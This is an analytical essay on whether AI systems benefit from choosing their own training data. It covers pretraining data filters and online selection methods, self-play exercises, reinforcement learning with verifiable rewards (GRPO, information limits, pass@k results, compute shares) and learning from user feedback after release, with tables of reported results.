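A thorough way to judge a document is to calculate how training on it would change the model's weights, but that takes about as much computation as training on it. If a system scores two documents for each one it keeps, it does about three units of work, two to choose and one to train, while random sampling does one. Unless the system can reuse some of that work, the documents it keeps have to be about three times as useful as random ones to match random sampling. In 2023, Kaddour and colleagues found that the gains from choosing data largely vanish for language models once the computation spent choosing is counted.

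Developers can avoid most of this computation by filtering the text once, before training. They can also look for ways to score documents with less computation while the model trains, or have the model invent its own exercises.

### Filters that engineers write

FineWeb-Edu, a typical filtered collection, contains web pages that a classifier scored 3 or higher for educational quality on a scale from 0 to 5. Other filters select text that resembles good explanations, or remove pages that a small language model predicts unusually poorly.

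Such filters can be very effective. *AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports that on NanoChat, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, replacing the FineWeb-Edu dataset with NVIDIA's ClimbMix cut training time by 27%. That supports Gwern's view that having the right data matters more than having more data. But NVIDIA's engineers designed the process that produced ClimbMix, and the model being trained had no part in it, just as the earlier classifier had no part in balancing its photos of cats and dogs.

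AutoData gives the engineer's job to an AI agent. The agent writes a program that selects about 2.6% of ClimbMix, using features such as a document's length, topic and variety of wording. A small model then trains on a sample of that selection, and the agent uses the result to write a better program. Each search tested 200 programs, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. AutoData then used the best programs, unchanged, to select data for larger models. The table gives the results for the largest, which has 1.3 billion weights.

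| How the data were selected | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Score on 22 tasks (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.7055 | 0.2609 |
| AutoData, searching for low loss | 0.7065 | 0.2647 |
| AutoData, searching for high task scores | 0.7064 | 0.2727 |
| RegMix, which adjusts the share of each topic | 0.7124 | 0.2567 |
| Filter for medium difficulty | 0.7267 | 0.2535 |
| Filter for resemblance to good explanations | 0.7499 | 0.2470 |

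AutoData clearly beat human-designed filters, but random choice did about as well on prediction loss. At the four smaller sizes, the better AutoData program beat random choice by 0.0004 to 0.0015. Its advantage on the 22 tasks was larger at 1.3 billion weights, but Meng and colleagues note that the gains in task scores are not statistically significant.

The loss column is biased against every filter because the test text came from ClimbMix itself. A random sample has the same mix of documents as the test, and changing that mix tends to make the loss worse. The task scores don't have this bias, but the human-designed filters also score below random choice on the tasks. A likely reason is that NVIDIA had already removed most of the text that a filter would catch.

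The winning programs were also fairly close to random choice. The one that searched for low loss took a third of its documents at random. It chose the rest by drawing three documents at a time, scoring them, adding random noise to the scores and keeping the document with the highest result. The other program took half of its documents at random. Finding such a program took 800 ten-minute training runs, or about 133 hours on one high-end graphics processor, while a random sample needs no search.

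Even a bigger win would only partly fit Gwern's mechanism. The agent learned from results, but it chose data for a different model, and its own program stayed the same regardless of how that model's training went. AutoData resembles the agents that edit training code in this respect.

### Choosing as the model learns

A page that explains fractions may be useful early in training and useless once the model has mastered them. Online selection tries to account for this by scoring documents against the model's current state.

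The usual score starts from a target, a set of texts or questions on which the model should improve. The program calculates which change to the weights would most reduce the model's error on the target, then compares it with the change each document would cause. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the best change for the target is (2, 1). A document that would change them by (1, 1) scores 2×1 + 1×1 = 3. One that would change them by (1, −2) scores 0. One that would change them by (−1, 0) scores −2, which means it would make the model worse at the target.

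*OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) refines this score by subtracting points from a document whose effect overlaps with those already in the batch, so that ten copies of a good page aren't all selected. It then picks documents at random, favoring those with higher scores, rather than simply taking the top ones, because any single estimate of the target is noisy. Wang and colleagues report that OPUS beat random selection by an average of 2.2 percentage points across ten tests and added 4.7% to the computation. They also continued training Qwen3-8B, an existing model, on scientific text, and found that half a billion tokens chosen by OPUS improved it more than all 3 billion in the collection.

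Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, found that OPUS added much more computing time when they ran it themselves. Training a model with 124 million weights on random documents took 28.8 hours of processor time. With OPUS it would have taken 125 to 209 hours, depending on the version. After equal time, the OPUS model was behind the one trained on random documents.

Much of the disagreement may come from the length of the texts. OPUS scores two texts for each one it keeps, but only the first 512 tokens of each. Wang and colleagues trained one of their models on sequences of 24,576 tokens, so scoring covered about 4% as many tokens as training. With sequences of 2,048 tokens, like those of Fan and Jaggi, scoring would cover half as many tokens as training.

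DAiSy, Fan and Jaggi's own method, avoids scoring each candidate document with the language model. When the language model trains on a document, the program can get that document's true score with little extra computation. A very simple second model learns from these scores to predict the value of documents the language model hasn't seen. It keeps learning throughout the run, so its predictions adjust as the language model learns.

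Fan and Jaggi compared DAiSy with random selection and with two fixed rules. One rule was to train on FineWeb-Edu, the filtered collection, and the other was to pick the documents whose content most resembled the target. The target for both DAiSy and the similarity rule was a set of 721 very educational web pages. The scores are averages over eight tests, for runs in which the selectors kept 1/64 of the text they chose from.

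| How the data were selected | 124 million weights | 720 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| Fixed similarity to the target | 44.2% | 50.6% |
| Fixed filter (FineWeb-Edu) | 45.1% | 52.2% |
| DAiSy | 46.5% | 53.1% |

This is the best evidence in pretraining for Gwern's claim. DAiSy learned from results how to choose data, and it beat the similarity rule by more than two points with almost the same compute. Its lead over the filter was smaller. At 720 million weights, the filter alone delivered about three quarters of DAiSy's gain over random selection, and DAiSy took about 12% more processor time than plain training. Each result comes from a single run, so DAiSy's 0.9-point lead over the filter could be partly luck. The lead did persist after a later stage of training on conversations, where DAiSy's best score was 0.8 points above the filter's.

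### The target does much of the work

DAiSy's gains depend on the goal people set. When Fan and Jaggi replaced the educational pages with an even sample of ordinary web topics, the gains disappeared. The method can find documents that serve a goal, but in this experiment it didn't identify a better goal than broad coverage.

DAiSy did even better when its target was questions from five of the tests, averaging 54.1% at 720 million weights. A less selective version matched random selection's final result on held-out test questions after training on 4.7 times fewer tokens. The target questions came from the tests' training sets, so the model had not seen the questions it was scored on. But its predictions of ordinary web text got much worse. Its accuracy also fell from 42.9% to 37.6% on LAMBADA, a test outside the target that involves predicting a missing word from a long passage. For a general-purpose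 model, some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from trading broad ability for performance on the target.

Selection can also drift in unintended ways. In an experiment with six languages, the target included a share of each, but about half of the available text was Chinese. DAiSy drew around 80% of its tokens from Chinese text, and the model got worse at the other five languages.

Another problem appears when text runs short. Fan and Jaggi limited the supply to 10 billion tokens, so a full training run had to reuse documents. A version of DAiSy that relied heavily on old scores kept selecting the same small set of documents until the model overfitted, learning them too closely and doing worse on new text. A version that relied less on old scores avoided this, but it kept only a little over half of the gain that DAiSy had made with unlimited text. This case matters to leading developers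 because high-quality public text could run out between 2026 and 2028, according to projections cited by Wang and colleagues.

### Exercises that the model invents

A model that sets its own exercises can't run out of them. (Every rollout in RL is also data that the model produces, but there a developer usually supplies the task.)

Zhao and colleagues introduced the best-known system of this kind, Absolute Zero, in 2025. As *SPADE* (2026) describes it, a single language model writes exercises about short programs and then tries to solve them. In some exercises, the model must predict a program's output, in others find an input that produces a given output, and in others write a program that fits a set of examples. A computer checks the answers by running the code, so people don't have to write the questions or the solutions. The only starting material was a program that returns its input.

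The model gets a reward for solving exercises and another for writing good ones:

reward for an exercise = 1 − (share of attempts that succeed)

An exercise earns a reward of 0 if the model solves it in all eight attempts, 0.5 if it solves it in four, and 0.875 if it solves it in one. As the model improves, old exercises stop earning rewards and it has to write harder ones, which creates a curriculum that nobody planned. The formula alone would give an impossible exercise the highest reward, so such a system must also withhold the reward when every attempt fails.

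This comes closer to Gwern's picture than any filter does, because the model chooses what to practise, the results shape how it chooses, and its choices change as it learns. *LongZero* (2026) traces this development. Researchers first replaced human labels by rewarding a model for being confident or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. They then stopped relying on human questions too. In R-Zero, for example, one model sets challenges and another solves them, and both improve together. Later systems extended the idea to games and agents, and LongZero applies it to reasoning over long texts. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a judge.

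*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) applies the idea to a model with random weights, before it has seen any text. A generator writes programs, a computer runs them, and the learner is trained to predict their output. RL rewards the generator for programs that push the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. This should discourage both trivial programs, which hardly move the weights, and pure noise, which moves them in no consistent direction.

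As the researchers added computation, the learner got steadily better at predicting real data that it had never trained on. This was surprising because the programs contained no human text. It suggests that some of what a model learns from text is a general skill at spotting patterns, which it could learn elsewhere. But made-up programs contain no facts about the world, so they can replace only part of the usual data.

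Difficulty is also an imperfect guide to what is worth learning. A long and pointless calculation is hard, but practising it may help with nothing else. A model can also write a thousand exercises that look different but all train the same skill. Two works that J-Zero cites address such problems. The title of one refers to a "diversity illusion" in self-play, and the title of the other states that self-play helps only if the invented material contains information the model can learn.

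Some developers generate logic puzzles with ordinary programs that follow a fixed rule. These puzzles provide a baseline for exercises that a model sets for itself, which should work better for the same total computation, including what the model spends writing them.

### What developers use

According to Wang and colleagues, most large pretraining projects filter or reweight their text once, before training starts. Several of these researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, so they are in a good position to know. NVIDIA prepared ClimbMix this way. Leading developers publish few details about the data for their newest models, so some may already use online selection.

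| Test | Fixed filters | Online selection | Self-set exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the system itself make the choice? | No; engineers or a separate agent do | Yes, towards a target that people set | Yes, within types of exercise that people set |
| Did it learn from results how to choose? | Only AutoData's agent | Yes in DAiSy; OPUS and the preference study used written rules | Yes |
| Does this beat a fixed rule or random choice at equal cost? | AutoData beat other filters but roughly tied with random choice | Yes in DAiSy, with one run per result; no for preference pairs | Unclear |
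| Is it in ordinary use in leading systems? | Yes | No public sign of it in pretraining | Mostly in research |

Fixed filters produce data that can be reused, an advantage that comparisons of single training runs leave out. Once a filter has run, developers can train any number of models on the result, as everyone who uses ClimbMix does. Online selection adds computation to every run and makes the data depend on the model, so a developer comparing two designs can no longer be sure that both were trained on the same text. A gain of about a point over a good filter may not be worth these drawbacks.

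## Learning from outcomes during training

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text it trains on, so nobody has to pick it. Gwern put this kind of learning in the outermost of his five levels, alongside robots and experiments, and expected it to outperform anything that learns only from fixed data.

The most important version for language models uses verifiable rewards. An automatic check computes the reward, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running a program's tests.

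### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers divide 360 exactly. The right answer is 24. The model makes eight attempts, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. In two of them it breaks 360 into prime factors and gets 24. In the other six it lists the divisors one by one and misses some. A program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.

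GRPO, the standard method, then scores each attempt against its group:

score = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success scores 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure scores −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The training program adjusts the weights in proportion to these scores, making the tokens in the two successes more likely and the tokens in the six failures less likely. Factoring then becomes more common. If four of the next eight attempts succeed, each success scores +1 and each failure −1. A single success among eight would score about +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

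Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so a pointless remark in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the factoring. This mostly evens out over many attempts, since pointless remarks turn up in failures too.

If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every score is 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that such a group adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. The same happens when all eight succeed. So the model learns nothing from the problems furthest beyond its ability, where it has the most to learn.

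Gwern's robot arm faces the same limit, since it has to succeed at one grip before it can build on that success. Gwern acknowledges this limit, citing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are so rare that a learner that explores through occasional random moves gains almost nothing from being an agent.

### At most one bit

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL is also wasteful when it works, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). His measure is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A reward that records only success or failure carries at most 1 bit. It carries less when the result is predictable. If the model succeeds with probability p:

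information per attempt = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The table also gives the chance that eight attempts all turn out the same way, in which case GRPO learns nothing from them.

| Success rate | Information per attempt | Chance that all eight attempts match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 99.2% |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 92.3% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 43.0% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 43.0% |
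| 99% | 0.081 bits | 92.3% |

Pretraining provides far more information per token than learning from outcomes. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already predict much of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text supply 30,000 bits. An attempt at a hard maths problem can be just as long, but its outcome supplies at most 1 bit. The same limit applies to an agent's attempt at a long software task, which might take a million tokens.

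The bottom rows of the table matter particularly for agents, because unsupervised work often needs a success rate above 99%. At that rate, another success provides almost no new information for training, so going from mostly reliable to very reliable takes many attempts with this kind of reward.

Ord notes that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. He also notes that developers can raise the limit for training on outcomes by giving partial credit. The bits differ in value too, since much of the information from pretraining is about things like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

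Defenders of RL mainly reply by pointing to that difference in value. RL rewards a model for solving problems, while pretraining rewards it for predicting text and improves its problem solving only as a side effect. In the divisor example, the model already knew how to factor and how to list divisors, so it needed only a few bits to learn which method to use. It might not have learned that from thousands of bits about how people phrase their answers.

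The reply depends on the model already knowing a lot. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce any particular ten-token sentence about once in 10⁵⁰ tries. It would never be rewarded for writing one, so RL would have nothing to reinforce. Pretraining raises the success rate enough for rewards to carry information. I think both sides' figures can hold because RL supplies very few bits, and a few bits are enough for a model that needs only a small correction.

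Ord's explanation for RL's success is different but compatible. He suspects that RL's gains are narrow. RL can take a system far past human level at one task, as with DeepMind's Go and Atari programs, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of topics that its developers never had in mind. If Ord is right, RL should improve models mainly at the kinds of work that developers train them on. Agents are strong in software and weak where work is hard to check, which fits that prediction but also fits other explanations.

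### The four per cent

If RL only makes small corrections, researchers should be able to find them. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a copy they had trained with GRPO on maths problems. On 120 AIME competition problems, RL raised the share of right answers on a single try from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then had the two models write answers together. At each position, a program compared the models' most likely next tokens. Where these matched, the base model wrote the token. Where they differed, the program used the RL model's choice. They differed at only about 4% of positions, yet the combination got 18.4% right, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%).

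Several simpler changes to the base model did much less:

| What the researchers changed | Right on a single try |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| Forced the answer to begin with "Alright", as the RL model's answers do | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own likeliest token wherever the models differed | 14.7% |
| The RL model's token wherever the models differed | 18.4% |
| Inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

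The first word alone accounts for about a third of the gain, which suggests that RL partly works by putting the model into a style of working it had already learned from its training text. The rest of the gain is harder to imitate. The RL model writes "Wait" nearly six times per answer and often follows it with a useful check, such as whether it has counted something twice. When the researchers inserted the word by rule, it interrupted reasoning that was going well, and accuracy fell by more than half. Most of the changed tokens were ordinary changes of wording rather than words like "Wait".

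The change is larger than "4% of tokens" suggests. The combined answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained roughly 250 substitutions, and each substitution affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. The base model's own answers were only about half as long. The method also has to run the RL model at every position to determine which tokens to replace, so it locates the gain but doesn't provide a way to get it without RL.

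### New abilities or better odds

A second way to examine the gain from RL is to give the base model more tries. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. RL clearly raises pass@1, but in 2025 Yue and colleagues found that the advantage can vanish when k is large. They concluded that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

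Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern:

| Model | 1 try | 16 tries | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Base model with the RL model's token where they differed | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

By 256 tries, the base model has caught up with the RL model, partly because RL makes a model's answers more alike. Across 16 attempts, the base model began in 15.6 different ways on average and the RL model in 3.2. The combination kept more of the base model's variety and solved more problems than the RL model. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that RL creates new lines of reasoning.

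The base model's catching up is less impressive than it looks, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but a base model whose wrong answers vary more has more chances to be right by accident, and pass@256 counts a problem as solved even if the only correct answer was accidental.

Cai and colleagues report that RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve if a stronger model supplies some solutions. Their method first gives the model 256 tries at each training problem to find those at or just past its limit. A stronger model then writes solutions for 20 of these, and the model trains on them. Next, the model trains with ordinary GRPO on problems that are hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every attempt fails. They ran this cycle three times. Averaged over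 five models and three tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points with this method and fell by 0.5 with plain RL.

The five base models failed a test problem in all 256 tries in 538 cases. After the curriculum, the models solved the problem in 226 of these cases, but they also failed in 38 cases where they had succeeded before, so the total number of failures fell only to 350.

This result is only suggestive. The gain came partly from the stronger model's solutions, which showed the weaker model something it had failed to find. The main comparison has no group that saw those solutions without RL, so it can't separate the two effects. Results for plain RL also varied widely around the average. Plain RL raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did, but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on easier problems from 73.6% to 55.4%.

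The starting scores are also oddly low. Before any extra training, Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the AIME 2024 problems and 12% of the AIME 2025 problems within 256 tries. The base version of Qwen3-8B that Zhang and colleagues tested solved 68% of their AIME problems in the same number of tries. Another of the five models, which DeepSeek had already trained to reason, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on a single try. Something in the set-up seems to have held these models back, perhaps a tight limit on output length. If so, part of what they learned in training may have been to finish within that limit.

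So the experiments on small models mostly support Yue and colleagues. But on long tasks, where every step has to go right, better odds on each step amount to a new ability in practice. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish a 20-step task about once in a million tries. If training raises that rate to 95%, the model will finish more than a third of the time, so its users can now get the job done with it even though it has learned no new kind of step.

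### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave the best-known version of the view that prediction matters more than agency. He compared intelligence to strength in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, a 2023 post on the blog Windows on Theory. He can't lift as much as a champion strongwoman, but he could with a forklift. The strength belongs to him and the forklift together, and most of it comes from the forklift, which has no goals of its own.

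Barak argued that a pretrained language model can be an "intelligence forklift". Developers spent the vast majority of a GPT model's computing budget on teaching it to continue text, and a model that does this well enough can solve almost any problem that can be expressed in text. The agent it serves may be a person or another AI, which developers may build from the same model by fine-tuning, RL or prompting. Barak accepts that people will build agents, but he expects those agents to get most of their intelligence from the pretrained model. Since many agents can share one model, he thinks a world of many competing agents is more likely than one in which a single agent dominates.

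If that is right, the second half of Gwern's argument is much weaker. Agents would still be better at acting, but their intelligence wouldn't have come from acting and choosing.

Gwern's view is closer to this than one might expect. He calls RL a terrible way to learn complex things from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control them. His example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. It first learned to predict the moves in a database of human games, which on Gwern's account made it about as good as a professional. It then played against itself, found positions that weren't in the database, and became superhuman. The first stage corresponds to Barak's forklift. The second stage made AlphaGo better than the people it had learned from, which predicting their moves alone would probably not have done.

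After GPT-3 appeared, Gwern also wrote that imitation learning is a form of RL. By that definition, pretraining on human text would count as RL too, and Barak's forklift would be evidence for Gwern. I don't think the definition helps him, because it makes the claim about agents impossible to test, just as counting attention as a choice does. A model that predicts a fixed text gets no feedback on how its own attempts would have turned out.

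### Where the computing goes

Barak's argument rests partly on the claim that pretraining takes nearly all the computing. This was true when he wrote it. Developers publish little about how they divide their computing, but the available figures suggest that the claim no longer holds for some models.

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates that training OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, took about 1.01 times as much computing as training its base model alone. The news site The Decoder reported that in 2025 reasoning training typically took 10²³ to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is 1% or less of the more than 10²⁶ used in the largest training runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 3. But in July 2025, xAI showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4 which suggested that RL had used about as much computing as pretraining.

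The highest figure comes from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that 85% of the model's computing went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. That would be nearly six times the computing used for the base model. But *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that the training includes further pretraining on code before the RL starts, and Cursor doesn't give a separate figure for RL. Cursor also got its base model from another company, so the figure isn't typical of a developer that has to pay to train the base model too.

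| Model | What the figure compares | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | RL with pretraining, as Ord estimates it | About 1% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | RL with pretraining, from xAI's chart | About 100% |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | Further pretraining and RL, as a share of all computing | 85% |

Even a clearly stated percentage for RL's share of training compute could refer to either chip time or arithmetic. These differ because the model spends much of its time in RL generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 5 to 20% of their peak speed in RL and 15 to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that split chip time equally between the two would do only a third of its arithmetic in RL.

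Figures for the leading models of late 2026 are scarcer still. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A better model therefore need not have used more computing than Grok 3 did, though this total doesn't show how much was RL. Post-training covers everything after pretraining, including RL with verifiable rewards. To give a rough sense of its scale, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in a November talk titled *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the resources now needed for complete frontier post-training with the situation of pretraining in early 2023, when it was moving out of reach for most researchers.

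How much computing a stage uses is in any case a poor measure of how much it contributes. A better check is to hold the base model fixed and see what changes. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same version of Kimi K2.5:

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% |
| CursorBench v3.1 | 52.2% | 63.2% |

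OpenAI may have unintentionally run the same experiment on a larger scale. The outside analyst firm SemiAnalysis says that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more RL. If that's correct, the base model, Barak's forklift, stayed the same while what people could do with it changed a great deal.

Pretraining is still important. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute, and SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its problems with pretraining. Both companies evidently think that a better base model is worth paying for. It may not make sense to ask which stage contributes more, because each depends on the other. A model that hasn't been pretrained never earns its first reward in RL, and a pretrained model solves hard problems only occasionally until it is trained with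 RL.

### Does more RL keep paying?

Starting from 1% of the budget, a developer can multiply its RL tenfold for very little. Ord's second argument is that this couldn't last.

He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, a hundredfold increase in thinking at inference raised the score on AIME from about 20% to 80%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in RL training raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. Within each chart, every tenfold increase adds about the same number of points, so going from 20% to 80% with RL alone would take a ten-thousandfold increase. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this reasonably well, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase.

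How much a tenfold increase in RL adds to total training compute depends on how much RL was already being used. Going from 1% to 10% of the pretraining compute raises the total by about 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times more RL, which would use five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before RL stopped producing gains for little added compute.

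Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions how strong the charts are as evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, there are few data points, and the slope depends on the training method. In one study at a much smaller scale, each increase in compute improved performance more than twice as much with an improved method as with GRPO. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the cost.

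The two sides agree that much of RL's benefit comes from longer reasoning. When Ord compared an early Claude reasoning model with its likely predecessor, RL gave some improvement at the same answer length, but most of the gain came from the model's new ability to use about 30 times as many tokens well. The gains from RL and longer reasoning therefore overlap and can't simply be added together. Ord infers that users will have to keep paying for longer answers. Epoch AI replies that the price of any given level of ability falls by about five to ten times a year. It adds that RL makes some tasks possible that no amount of extra thinking could achieve without it, a stronger claim than the experiments on small models make.

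Progress did not slow in the year after Ord wrote, and METR's time horizons have grown faster than before. This counts against the more pessimistic readings of his argument, but not clearly against his figures for RL. Better methods, better base models and more thinking time may all have contributed to the progress, and the companies haven't published enough to separate their effects.

### Who chooses, and compared with what

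RL easily passes two of the four tests. A system trained with RL learns from results by definition, and developers of leading systems routinely use the method. Lambert lists RL with verifiable rewards as one of the three standard post-training methods, and OpenAI, xAI and Cursor all rely on it.

It is less clear that the system itself chooses what it learns from. The model writes its own attempts, so its training data depends on what it does, which is the difference from pretraining that Gwern cared about. But it doesn't usually choose what to try in order to learn more. Its attempts vary because a program samples tokens at random, and people choose the problems, the reward and the number of attempts. In the divisor example, the model factored 360 in two of its eight attempts by chance, not to test whether factoring worked.

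Zhang and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison of learned behaviour and fixed rules that accounts for computation. One fixed rule is to have the base model answer each problem 16 times and take the most common answer. Averaged over the four years of AIME problems, this gets 16.7% right and uses about 52,000 tokens per problem. The RL model gets 19.3% right with a single answer of about 6,500 tokens, so it does better than voting with about an eighth of the computation at inference. The fixed rules for inserting "Wait" did worse than the unmodified base model.

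That calculation leaves out the cost of RL training, which a developer pays once and can spread over every later answer. A stricter test would start with two copies of the same base model and spend as much on RL for one as on more pretraining for the other. Ord's estimates suggest that pretraining would help more if the RL budget were already large, and that RL would help much more if the model had received almost none. No developer has published that comparison for a leading model.

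This training can produce either a tool AI or an agent AI. A model that learned from outcomes on maths problems can still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Composer 2.5 learned from outcomes on long coding jobs, and Cursor advertises that the model stays on its goal through hundreds of calls to outside programs. The training method is much the same in both cases, and most of the difference comes from the tasks the developer chose.

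## Learning from outcomes after release

A language model's weights normally stop changing once its developer releases it, so it can repeat the same mistakes in later conversations even after users correct it, complain to it or delete what it wrote. Gwern expected better systems to use this feedback. His closing list of claims describes networks that users reward for useful results, which he thought would make later results more relevant.

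Continual learning is a lasting change to a model's weights caused by what happens after its release. To a user, it looks the same as other ways an AI can remember a correction. The correction may still be in the current conversation, the model may have saved it in a note, or the developer may have trained a new version on usage data.

### One correction, four methods

Suppose an accountant asks an AI for the third-quarter total, and it adds up sales from July to September. The accountant replies that the company's financial year starts in April, so the third quarter runs from October to December.

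| Method | What persists | For whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting within one conversation | The text of the correction | The accountant | Until the conversation ends or grows too long for the model to read |
| Saving notes | A written rule | Anyone whose sessions load the notes | Until someone deletes or overwrites the note |
| Periodic retraining | At most a general habit, in new weights | Everyone who uses the new version | Until later training removes it |
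| Continual learning | A change to the weights | Everyone who uses the changed copy | Until later learning overwrites it |

A note is probably enough for this correction. It is short, and the accountant can read and delete it. But the model has to apply the note correctly every time, and some skills, such as telling a fraudulent invoice from one that is merely unusual, are hard to write down.

Periodic retraining is a poor way to learn from the correction. One message among millions would barely affect the weights, and if the model did learn that the third quarter starts in October, it would be wrong for most other companies. At best, the next version would learn to ask when a company's financial year starts.

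With continual learning, the accountant's copy would retain the dates without a note. It might also use them to infer things the accountant never mentioned, such as when to expect the annual audit. Continual learning differs from periodic retraining partly in speed. If a developer releases a retrained model every few hours, its users have something close to continual learning, except that they all get the same changes.

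### What YouTube measured

YouTube's switch from next-video prediction to REINFORCE is the main historical case for learning from users' responses. Gwern's account of it relies on a talk by the lead author, Minmin Chen. (He dates the talk to May 2019, but Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, dates it to February.)

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a narrower change. The RL model was one of many programs that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the nominations before viewers saw any. The RL model's reward came from signals such as clicks and watch time, added up over the next 4 to 10 hours. New viewing data entered its training in under 24 hours.

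Such data is biased because viewers can respond only to videos that an earlier system showed them. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10. The old system shows the worst item ten times as often as the best, so both earn the same total reward in the logs. Items in the middle earn three times as much, so a model trained on the logged rewards without correction learns to prefer them. Giving more weight to rewards from items that the old system rarely showed lets the model find the best one.

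They tested three changes on real viewers:

| Change | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Picking some recommendations at random, weighted towards the promising ones, and training on the responses | Always showing the top-scoring videos | Viewing time up 0.07% |
| Correcting for what earlier systems had shown | The same model without the correction | No significant change in viewing time; videos viewed up 0.53% |
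| Adapting the correction to a page of several videos | The ordinary correction | Viewing time up 0.85%; videos viewed down 0.16% |

None of these experiments compares RL with next-video prediction, so the paper doesn't measure the switch that Gwern describes. Chen's remark about the largest launch improvement in two years may refer to a launch whose figures YouTube never published. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each improved version became the baseline for the next test, so the three gains can't be added up.

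The test of random picks is the fairest of the three because both models trained on the same amount of data. The 0.07% gain may understate the value of random picks, since only 5% of users saw them. The test is direct evidence for Gwern's argument that a system can learn more by trying things it wouldn't otherwise have tried, though people decided how much randomness to use.

*Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube* (Tandon 2025) describes a newer YouTube recommender, built from Google's Gemini, that complicates the case for RL. YouTube again trains by prediction, hiding one video in a viewer's watch history and having the model fill the gap. Tandon called the recommender the biggest improvement in recommendation quality in recent years but gave no figures. The model still learns after release, because YouTube updates it over days or hours so that it can recommend, for example, a music video released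 that morning. Fresh data therefore seem to matter a great deal to YouTube, whether or not the training uses RL.

*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the RL method to whole viewing sessions. Its system still learns only from recorded sessions and can't try out a recommendation to see what happens.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

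Cursor retrains its models on live feedback several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of which suggestions people accepted.

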